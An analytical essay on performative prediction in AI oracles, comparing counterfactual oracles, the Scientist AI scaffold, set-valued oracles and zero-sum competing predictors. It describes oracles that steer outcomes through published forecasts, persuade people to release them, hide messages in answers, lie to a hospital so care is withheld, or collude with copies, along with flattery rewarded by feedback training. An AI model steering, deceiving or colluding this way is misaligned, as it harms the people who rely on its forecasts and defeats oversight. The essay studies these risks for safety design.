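Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the consequences of its prediction when choosing what to predict, including both what the prediction causes and what it is evidence for. A causal decision theorist who seals her forecast in an envelope ignores the evidence her choice provides about the bank, but if she published the forecast, she would count its effect on depositors. A consequence-blind forecaster ignores both, so she holds the probability of a run fixed while she compares reports. This way of judging forecasts makes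 exactly the stable ones ratifiable.

A consequence-blind oracle can know that some oracle will publish a forecast and that depositors will react, as long as it doesn't use this knowledge to choose a more favourable outcome. Hudson and Treutlein think that a sophisticated oracle of this kind might still arrive at a fixed point by modelling a copy of itself whose forecast people read, and that nobody would know in advance which fixed point it would find.

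They give one reason for optimism, which is that training may favour honest models because they are simpler. A model that reports its honest estimates only has to work out the probabilities, while a model that maximizes its expected score must also work out which report would score best. On past data, this extra calculation never improves the score. The argument is plausible for a model trained only on archives. It is less reassuring if developers first train a general-purpose system to plan and pursue goals, because such a system can already do the extra calculation. Hudson lists search of this kind as another way steering could arise without a gradient that rewards it.

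A comment in *Can't we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?* says that training on forecasts people have already acted on rewards self-fulfilling prophecies, and that developers can avoid this by keeping those forecasts hidden until the events resolve. A reply says that a superintelligent model could work out that self-fulfilling prophecies exist even if no training example contained one. Both can be right, since hiding forecasts removes a reward for steering but not the ability to steer. The first comment is too broad, though, because ordinary gradient steps on published forecasts lead to self-fulfilling forecasts without rewarding a model for picking the one with the best score.

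### Myopia about later forecasts

People often hope that a myopic predictor will be safe, but "myopic" has several meanings. Hudson and Treutlein mainly discuss episodic myopia, where each prediction is one episode. An oracle that is myopic in this sense tries to make each prediction as accurate as possible and ignores how that prediction will affect later ones.

An oracle without this property could do harm to get easier questions. It would benefit from a rapid stream of simple questions if its goal were to maximize its total accuracy, or from no questions if its goal were to minimize its total error. In either case, it might give a false answer today to influence what people ask tomorrow.

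But episodic myopia doesn't stop a predictor from steering the event it is predicting. A newspaper that maximizes only today's score still does best by announcing a bank run with probability 1, because today's forecast affects today's depositors. To avoid this, it has to ignore the effect of its present forecast. Myopic retraining does ignore it, since each refit takes the latest data as given. The tests by Krueger and colleagues measure only episodic myopia, because in both of them the benefit of steering comes at the next step, so a learner could pass them and still announce that a bank run is certain.

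According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), most deployed recommender systems maximize engagement myopically, and standard training from human feedback is also myopic if each of a model's responses is treated as a single action. Such training doesn't reward a response for making the user easier to please next week, but it does reward the response's immediate effect on the person who rates it, including the effect of any flattery.

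Defining an episode by time instead of by prediction doesn't help much either. Hudson and Treutlein consider an oracle that cares only about the next short period. If that includes the outlook for its unresolved predictions, it can improve that outlook immediately by influencing people. If it values only predictions that resolve within the period, it has less opportunity to manipulate anyone, but no reason to be accurate about anything that resolves later.

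An oracle that cares only about its current prediction could still act as if it had long-term aims if it reasoned about what its choice implies for other copies of itself. Hudson and Treutlein describe an oracle that accepts a slightly worse score on one question because doing so is evidence that its past and future copies are doing the same, which makes the world more predictable for all of them. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) raises the same concern about language models. A model trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) might still pursue long-term goals if it learned from its training text to cooperate with similar agents.

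Hudson and Treutlein hope that training will produce oracles that ignore such connections, but an oracle that reasons from them would give the same answers on past data as one that doesn't. The value-based learner had no such theory of choice. It kept cooperating with its past self simply because its current action was correlated with its previous one.

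## Designs for predictors meant not to steer outcomes

Even if developers remove every reward for steering, they don't know what a model will forecast once people read its answers. Some researchers therefore want to change more than the training signal, with designs that control which forecasts count towards the score, who chooses among self-consistent forecasts, or what the forecasts are about.

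The newspaper's bank-run forecast is a convenient test for these designs. If the newspaper publishes a forecast of p, the probability of a run is again f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, so the only fixed point is 0.6. If it publishes nothing, the probability is 0.4, which we call the baseline.

### Scoring only the answers nobody read

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a counterfactual oracle. On a few randomly chosen days, the newspaper locks the forecast away unread, and an automatic system scores it after the outcome. On all other days the newspaper publishes the forecast and never scores it. The oracle's reward is

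R = I × S(p, y),

where S is a strictly proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the forecast was hidden and 0 if it was published.

A forecast that nobody reads can't change the outcome, so the usual guarantee for proper scoring rules holds. The oracle's best report is the probability of a run given that its forecast is hidden, which is 0.4. Since it has to answer before it learns whether the newspaper will publish, it reports 0.4 every day.

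Armstrong and O'Rourke address a much worse danger than a biased forecast. They assume that an oracle has unlimited intelligence and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it. They propose shutting the oracle down with a reward of zero before anyone reads a published answer, so that it gains nothing from persuading them. They also have to assume that it can't manipulate the automatic scoring system.

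A counterfactual oracle avoids several earlier difficulties because it doesn't look for a fixed point. Armstrong's perverse donor had written a cheque for £1,000,000, but she always gives £1 less than the charity predicts. The only self-consistent prediction was £0, whereas a counterfactual oracle predicts £1,000,000 and she gives £999,999. When there are several fixed points, the oracle doesn't have to choose between them, because the event has only one probability if nobody reads the answer.

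The drawback is that published answers can be wrong, and more training won't correct them. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 without a published prediction, the trained network predicted 6, and the company made 7.8 once that was published. A self-consistent prediction, one that would still be correct after publication, would have been 10.5. The network's error on hidden predictions went to zero, but its published predictions remained about 23 percent too low.

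Heitzig objects that the answer describes a world where nobody reads it, which anyone reading it knows is not the world they are in. A depositor who sees the newspaper's figure of 0.4 actually faces a risk of 0.5.

How much this matters depends on why people ask. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to prove false. In the drought example with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, a counterfactual oracle would announce 0.9, and residents would save enough water to lower the chance of dry taps to 0.18. The prediction would have worked as a warning, because the city would have learned what would happen if nobody acted. The depositor, however, needs to know the risk she faces now, which a counterfactual oracle can't provide.

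Training is also slow. If the newspaper hides 1 percent of its daily forecasts, it gets fewer than four scored forecasts a year. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes hiding answers only in the model that the system uses for planning. The newspaper would then not have to withhold real forecasts, but it would have no hidden forecasts to check the model against.

People must also find out what happens when the oracle's answer is hidden. Doctors who ask whether a treatment will work, for example, must still test it, or the forecast can't be scored. They also mustn't ask a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and predict what will happen after they read the second one's answer. Hudson and Treutlein expect people to break this rule, perhaps by rephrasing the question or splitting it into parts. The hidden forecasts would then no longer be free of the oracle's influence.

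Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of answers. This would stop an oracle from hiding a message in the digits of a profit forecast, as in one of Armstrong's examples. It wouldn't help a newspaper whose list included both 0.1 and 0.9 if either forecast would come true once published. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking questions of that kind.

### Counterfactual oracles that predict one another

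The design works less well if several organisations adopt it. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if its own answer is hidden, but its prediction takes into account that people will probably read the other's answer.

Suppose two newspapers each use such an oracle to forecast the bank run, and depositors respond to one forecast when the other is hidden. The first oracle's best report is then f(p₂), where p₂ is the second oracle's forecast, and the second's best report is f(p₁). Both conditions hold only if both oracles report 0.6. This is the fixed point that the design was supposed to avoid, and the oracles reach it even though each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its own forecast.

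Hudson and Treutlein say that fixed points are the only equilibria of such a pair. This is true of the bank run, but two oracles can also be in equilibrium with different forecasts, each of which would be correct if people read only the other. For example, the bridge jams unless the traffic service announces a chance of a jam above 1/2. One oracle could announce 0 because the other announces 1, which would keep drivers away. The other could announce 1 because the first announces 0, which would bring all the drivers to the bridge.

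The newspapers could prevent this by always hiding their forecasts on the same days, but competitors would have to coordinate to do so. Alternatively, each oracle could predict a world in which oracles don't exist. But people in that world would want to build one, so the oracle might predict the answers of its replacement. Imagining a world where oracles are impossible avoids this problem, but the oracle's answers may then be of little use for planning in ours. Hudson and Treutlein also say that nobody knows how to train such an oracle.

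They also suggest that an oracle could predict what would happen if people read the output of a much simpler system instead. If that system always announced 0.5, the newspaper's oracle would report f(0.5) = 0.55. This accounts for readers' reactions once, without searching for a fixed point, but someone still has to choose the simple system.

### The Scientist AI design

Bengio and colleagues separate estimating a probability from deciding what to publish, so they don't need hidden answers. A neural network called the Predictor only makes estimates, and ordinary code around it, called the Scaffold, determines what gets published.

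The Predictor learns from a fixed set of records, each marked either as an established fact or as something a source said. If a website says the Earth is flat, the record states only that the website said so, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. This is meant to make the network explain what people write and their goals in writing it, instead of imitating either. For the same reason, the plan is to train the Predictor from scratch, not from an existing language model.

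Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that it may not reward or select a Predictor because of the effects of its published answers. The newspaper may record each forecast and what happened after it, but it may use those records only to train a later Predictor. The later Predictor could then learn how readers respond to forecasts. Myopic retraining, by contrast, only moves the forecast towards the latest outcomes.

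Bengio and colleagues also define invariance formally, as a symmetry under relabellings of possible futures that keep the past the same and swap only equally probable futures. Training must treat a Predictor and its relabelled version alike, so it can't favour one of them for bringing about a particular future.

In their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line each turn. If the system announces any probability from 1/4 to 3/4 that the next step is to the right, that becomes the true probability, so all these forecasts are fixed points. A Predictor could use this freedom to steer the marker to position 10 by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker was to the left of 10, including at 5 and −5, and 1/4 whenever it was to the right. An invariant Predictor can't do this, because if it announces 3/4 at 5, it must announce 1/4 at the mirror-image position, −5. But it could still steer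 the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image.

Real outcomes rarely come in such symmetric pairs. A bank run and a quiet week, for example, aren't symmetric, so the formal symmetry probably gives little protection against a Predictor that favours one of them. The informal ban on rewarding consequences matters more in these cases.

### Choosing an answer in the open

If readers will react to a forecast, the Scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a run if the system announced 0.6, then repeats the query for other numbers. Bengio and colleagues treat each announcement as an intervention. The number is set from outside, so it can affect later events but is not evidence about earlier ones.

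The Predictor in effect estimates f, so each question it answers has a single right answer, even if f has several fixed points or none. The Scaffold then searches for an announcement p for which the Predictor's estimate of f(p) is p itself. The choice among fixed points therefore happens in code that people can read rather than inside the network.

Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to follow explicit, audited criteria. Under these criteria, it may prefer the fixed point with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all come true, the newspaper's Scaffold could publish 0.1. If there is no fixed point, it can publish the least wrong number. In the bridge example, that number is 1/2, which is still wrong by 1/2.

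The Scaffold can also withhold an answer. A guardrail compares the odds of a specified harm if the system publishes with the odds if it publishes nothing. In the bank-run example with one fixed point, publishing 0.6 raises the odds of a run from 2:3 to 3:2, a factor of 2.25. If the guardrail allowed the odds to double at most, the newspaper would publish nothing, even though 0.6 is an honest forecast. This assumes that silence is safer, which might not be true if depositors expected a forecast and became alarmed when none appeared.

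Picking 0.1 because fewer banks would fail is still steering, but people choose the criterion, and others can check it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical account of the same programme, suggests a different rule, under which the predictor would ignore consequences and publish the consistent answer that is least committal about the future.

Both rules require the Predictor to estimate what would happen after announcements the system has never made. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring that these estimates are accurate remains an open problem. Demski raised the same difficulty about learning which fixed points are available. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts influence outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It isn't clear how much the Predictor would learn from these situations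 about how frightened depositors behave.

### What the safety theorem assumes

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if publishing its answers, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount compared with never answering. The bound is

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

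R is the highest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by training loss. Training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a group by at most C. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The theorem follows in a few lines from the assumption that C exists. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues offer plausible arguments for this but no proof. They think R is small because serious harm would usually require many coordinated errors. Suppose a chatbot could harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 replies to each of them. If each error had an independent probability of 0.01, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that these numbers are only illustrative.

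The illustration's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent. A network that underestimated one kind of psychological harm would make most of those errors together, because they would have a common cause. The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training gives no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. This is reasonable, but a harmful bias could still be a side effect of something that training does reward. Neither C nor R can be calculated in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

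The argument also requires that an ideal Predictor, one that matched the Bayesian target exactly, would be safe behind the guardrail. This condition could fail if many individually acceptable answers added up to a serious harm. The prior and the data must also be neutral. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, or interactions between several Predictors, so it leaves open the problem of counterfactual oracles that predict one another.

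It also doesn't specify which fixed point to publish. A newspaper can cause a run with a single correct forecast of 0.9, without any coordinated errors. The Scaffold has to protect against that.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig wants to remove the choice among fixed points by letting the oracle report a set of probabilities. Requiring only that the true probability lie in the set after the oracle announces it is too weak. If 0.1 and 0.9 are both fixed points, the oracle could report either one as a set with one member, and a preference for smaller sets wouldn't decide between them. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also always meets the requirement, though it is useless as a prediction.

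He therefore imposes a stricter condition. Readers might act on only part of the set, as if that part were the whole answer. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result from readers acting on any of its subsets, including the empty one. The empty subset represents giving no answer, so the set always contains the baseline.

One can build the smallest such set from below. For the bank run with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p:

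1. Start with the baseline, 0.4.
2. Add the true probability if the newspaper announces 0.4, which is 0.5.
3. Add the probabilities that would follow from announcing any other part of the set so far, such as 0.55 for an announcement of 0.5.
4. Repeat until nothing new appears, and include any limit that the numbers approach.

The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set exists, because enlarging the announced set can add possible reactions but never remove any. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, it doesn't require f to be continuous.

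If the oracle may report only intervals, its answer often runs from the baseline to the fixed point that someone would reach by starting at the baseline and repeatedly correcting the forecast. Heitzig proves this on the assumptions that the reaction to single forecasts is continuous and never slopes downward, and that announcing an interval never leads to a probability outside the range that its individual members would produce. For the newspaper, the answer is the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, with the counterfactual oracle's answer at one end and the stable forecast at the other.

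### The founder's missing futures

The rule gives a less comfortable result for Heitzig's example of a startup founder. Her chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle makes no forecast, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true. A forecast of 0.4 would lower her chance to about 0.31, a forecast of 0.31 would lower it to about 0.23, and so on down to 0.1. The smallest set consists of the whole interval from 0.1 to about 0.26 and scattered points above it up to 0.4, so it excludes both 0.8 and 0.9.

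Corrections move nearby forecasts away from the fixed point at 0.8. The baseline is below that point, so corrections that start at the baseline never reach the better outcomes. Heitzig thinks it is right to leave those outcomes out of an interval, because someone who honestly started at the baseline wouldn't reach them. But the founder might reach 0.9 if the oracle announced it, and she would probably want to know that.

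The oracle's answer could also lower her chance of success. In the example, she reacts to the middle of the announced range, and a wider range moves her chance towards 0.4. By Heitzig's formula, hearing "between 0.1 and 0.4" would reduce her chance from 0.4 to about 0.22.

Heitzig also offers an even-handed version that includes every fixed point. It gives her the interval from 0.1 to 0.9, and her chance of success is then about 0.41. This avoids most of the damage but gives her very little information. He regards the choice between the two versions as a real modelling decision, so people still make a choice that affects her company, but only once and in advance.

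Sets can be unhelpful even when there is only one fixed point. In the drought example with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, the baseline is 0.9, and a forecast of 0.9 leads to 0.18. If we again assume that the outcome of announcing an interval stays within the range of outcomes its members would produce, the rule gives the interval from 0.18 to 0.9, although a forecast of exactly 0.5 would have been correct. When forecasts tend to defeat themselves, the rule can therefore lose a lot of precision even though the predictor had no choice between fixed points to begin with.

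### Competing predictors

In Hudson's design, predictors forecast what would happen under each action available to a decision-maker, who then picks one. If forecasts affect the outcome only through that choice, a forecast about a given action can't influence what happens once that action is chosen.

His example is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent risk without extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. No single forecast is correct, since a forecast above 70 percent lowers the risk to 20 percent and any other forecast leaves it at 90. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 percent, which denies these patients the care that would save most of them. If the hospital instead asks for forecasts conditional on giving and not giving the care, it gets 20 and 90 percent and can see that it should provide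 the care.

A single predictor could still improve its score by lying. Death without extra care is easier to predict than survival with it, so the predictor would get its best score by reporting that extra care raised the risk above 90 percent. The hospital would then withhold the care, and nobody would test the claim. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this with one predictor if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

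Hudson uses at least two predictors. Each predictor's reward is its score for the chosen action minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always sum to zero. If one predictor's false report makes the outcome easier to predict, the others' scores rise just as much and it gains nothing.

He proves that when the decision-maker goes by the most favourable forecast for each action, the best action is chosen in every equilibrium and the forecasts for it are honest. With two predictors, the argument is:

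1. Each can guarantee itself a score of zero by copying the other. Since the scores add up to zero, both must expect exactly zero in equilibrium.
2. Suppose one predictor makes some action look better than the best action really is, so that the hospital chooses an overrated action. The other could forecast that action honestly without changing the choice, and would get a positive score.
3. Suppose instead that one predictor underrates the best action. The other could forecast it honestly, the hospital would choose it, and the honest predictor would again get a positive score.

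Both cases contradict the first step, so neither can be an equilibrium. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat outcomes, actions and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind have this property, so developers can't expect the property to arise by accident.

### What competition requires

The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. If one predictor knew more than its rivals, they might be unable to exploit its lies. Predictors also have only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes. Hudson shows that always testing an action on which they disagree would give them a strict incentive, but then even small random errors could determine which action the decision-maker took.

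The list of actions has to be detailed enough. A diner who asks only which restaurant to visit might order something cheap because of forecasts that she wouldn't enjoy the meal. More detail means more actions to compare, but repeatedly halving the list would take about 20 comparisons to reduce a million actions to one.

Hudson tested zero-sum training in the simulation where small networks had learned to steer a decision-maker towards predictable actions. Some networks competed against an exact copy of themselves, and others against a slightly different version made by randomly switching off parts of the network. In both cases, accuracy across all eight actions and the decision-maker's payoff kept rising, unlike under ordinary scoring.

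Competition against an exact copy behaves much like a stop-gradient. The two forecasts always get the same score, so changing the chosen action doesn't change the difference between their scores. When Hudson retrained networks that had already learned to steer, this method did about as well as removing the gradient through the choice. Competition against slightly different copies removed more of the steering, and removed it faster, perhaps because when the forecasts disagreed slightly, the more accurate one was rewarded. These results are encouraging, but they come from a toy world with a simulated decision-maker.

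Zero-sum scores remove a reward for steering, but they can't prevent steering by predictors that optimize for something other than their score. Two copies of a model that favors a particular outcome could make the same false prediction to promote that outcome, and both would still score zero. The proof assumes that a rival would expose the false prediction, and a copy with the same objective might not.

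### How the designs compare

The bridge example has no fixed point, meaning that no forecast would come true once announced. If the traffic service announces nothing, everyone takes the bridge and it jams. The bank run example below is the earlier version, in which forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each come true if announced, and the baseline is 0.4.

| Design | What selects the outcome | Bridge with no fixed point | Bank run with three fixed points |
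| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual oracle | What would happen if nobody read the answer | Announces 1, and the bridge stays clear | Announces 0.4, and the true probability becomes about 0.36 |
| Scientist AI | Audited criteria in the Scaffold | Announces 1/2 or nothing | Announces 0.1 if the criterion is least harm |
| Set-valued oracle | A fixed rule and the baseline | Announces 0 to 1 | Announces 0.1 to 0.4 |
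| Joint scoring | The decision-maker's preferences | Forecasts traffic with and without a diversion | Forecasts the risk with and without a deposit guarantee |

Joint scoring gives the most useful answers when one person or institution controls the response. A regulator deciding whether to guarantee deposits could use it and wouldn't need a fixed point. The newspaper couldn't easily use it, because thousands of depositors react separately and nobody chooses for all of them.

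For a public forecast, the Scientist AI design is the most flexible of the other three, since it can either give depositors a single correct number or stay silent, but it is also the most complex. A counterfactual oracle is much simpler and suits warnings, as long as no other oracle is answering the same question. The set-valued oracle can answer every question, but its answer may be too wide to act on.

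### Influence and discretion

Heitzig defends using a fixed rule to determine an oracle's answer in advance. Heitzig argues that people ask for advice in order to be influenced by it, so only the oracle's discretion is dangerous, and a fixed rule removes that discretion.

A newspaper that always published the lowest fixed point would influence depositors every day, but it couldn't use its forecasts to pursue a hidden plan, as a capable system with aims of its own could. Trying to remove a predictor's influence can also lead to wrong answers, as it does with the counterfactual oracle.

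However, a fixed rule removes discretion only if the system's estimates are honest. Heitzig's rule takes as given what would happen after every possible answer, including no answer. Suppose the network estimated the founder's baseline as 0.81 instead of 0.4. The oracle would then report an interval from 0.81 to 0.9, and by Heitzig's formula her chance of success would become about 0.83. The outcome would fit the report, and nobody would find out what would have happened if the oracle had said nothing. Heitzig says it is an open question how to estimate reactions to reports that the oracle never makes. The Scaffold's choice among fixed points has the same problem.

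Influence can also do harm when nobody has any discretion. The founder's chance of success fell from 0.4 to 0.22 because of a rule that was fixed in advance and served no hidden aim. She had asked for the answer, but most depositors never asked the newspaper for a forecast, and they can lose their savings because other people read it. To protect them, someone has to compare the effects of publishing and staying silent, as the Scientist AI guardrail does, and must have the authority to withhold a correct forecast.
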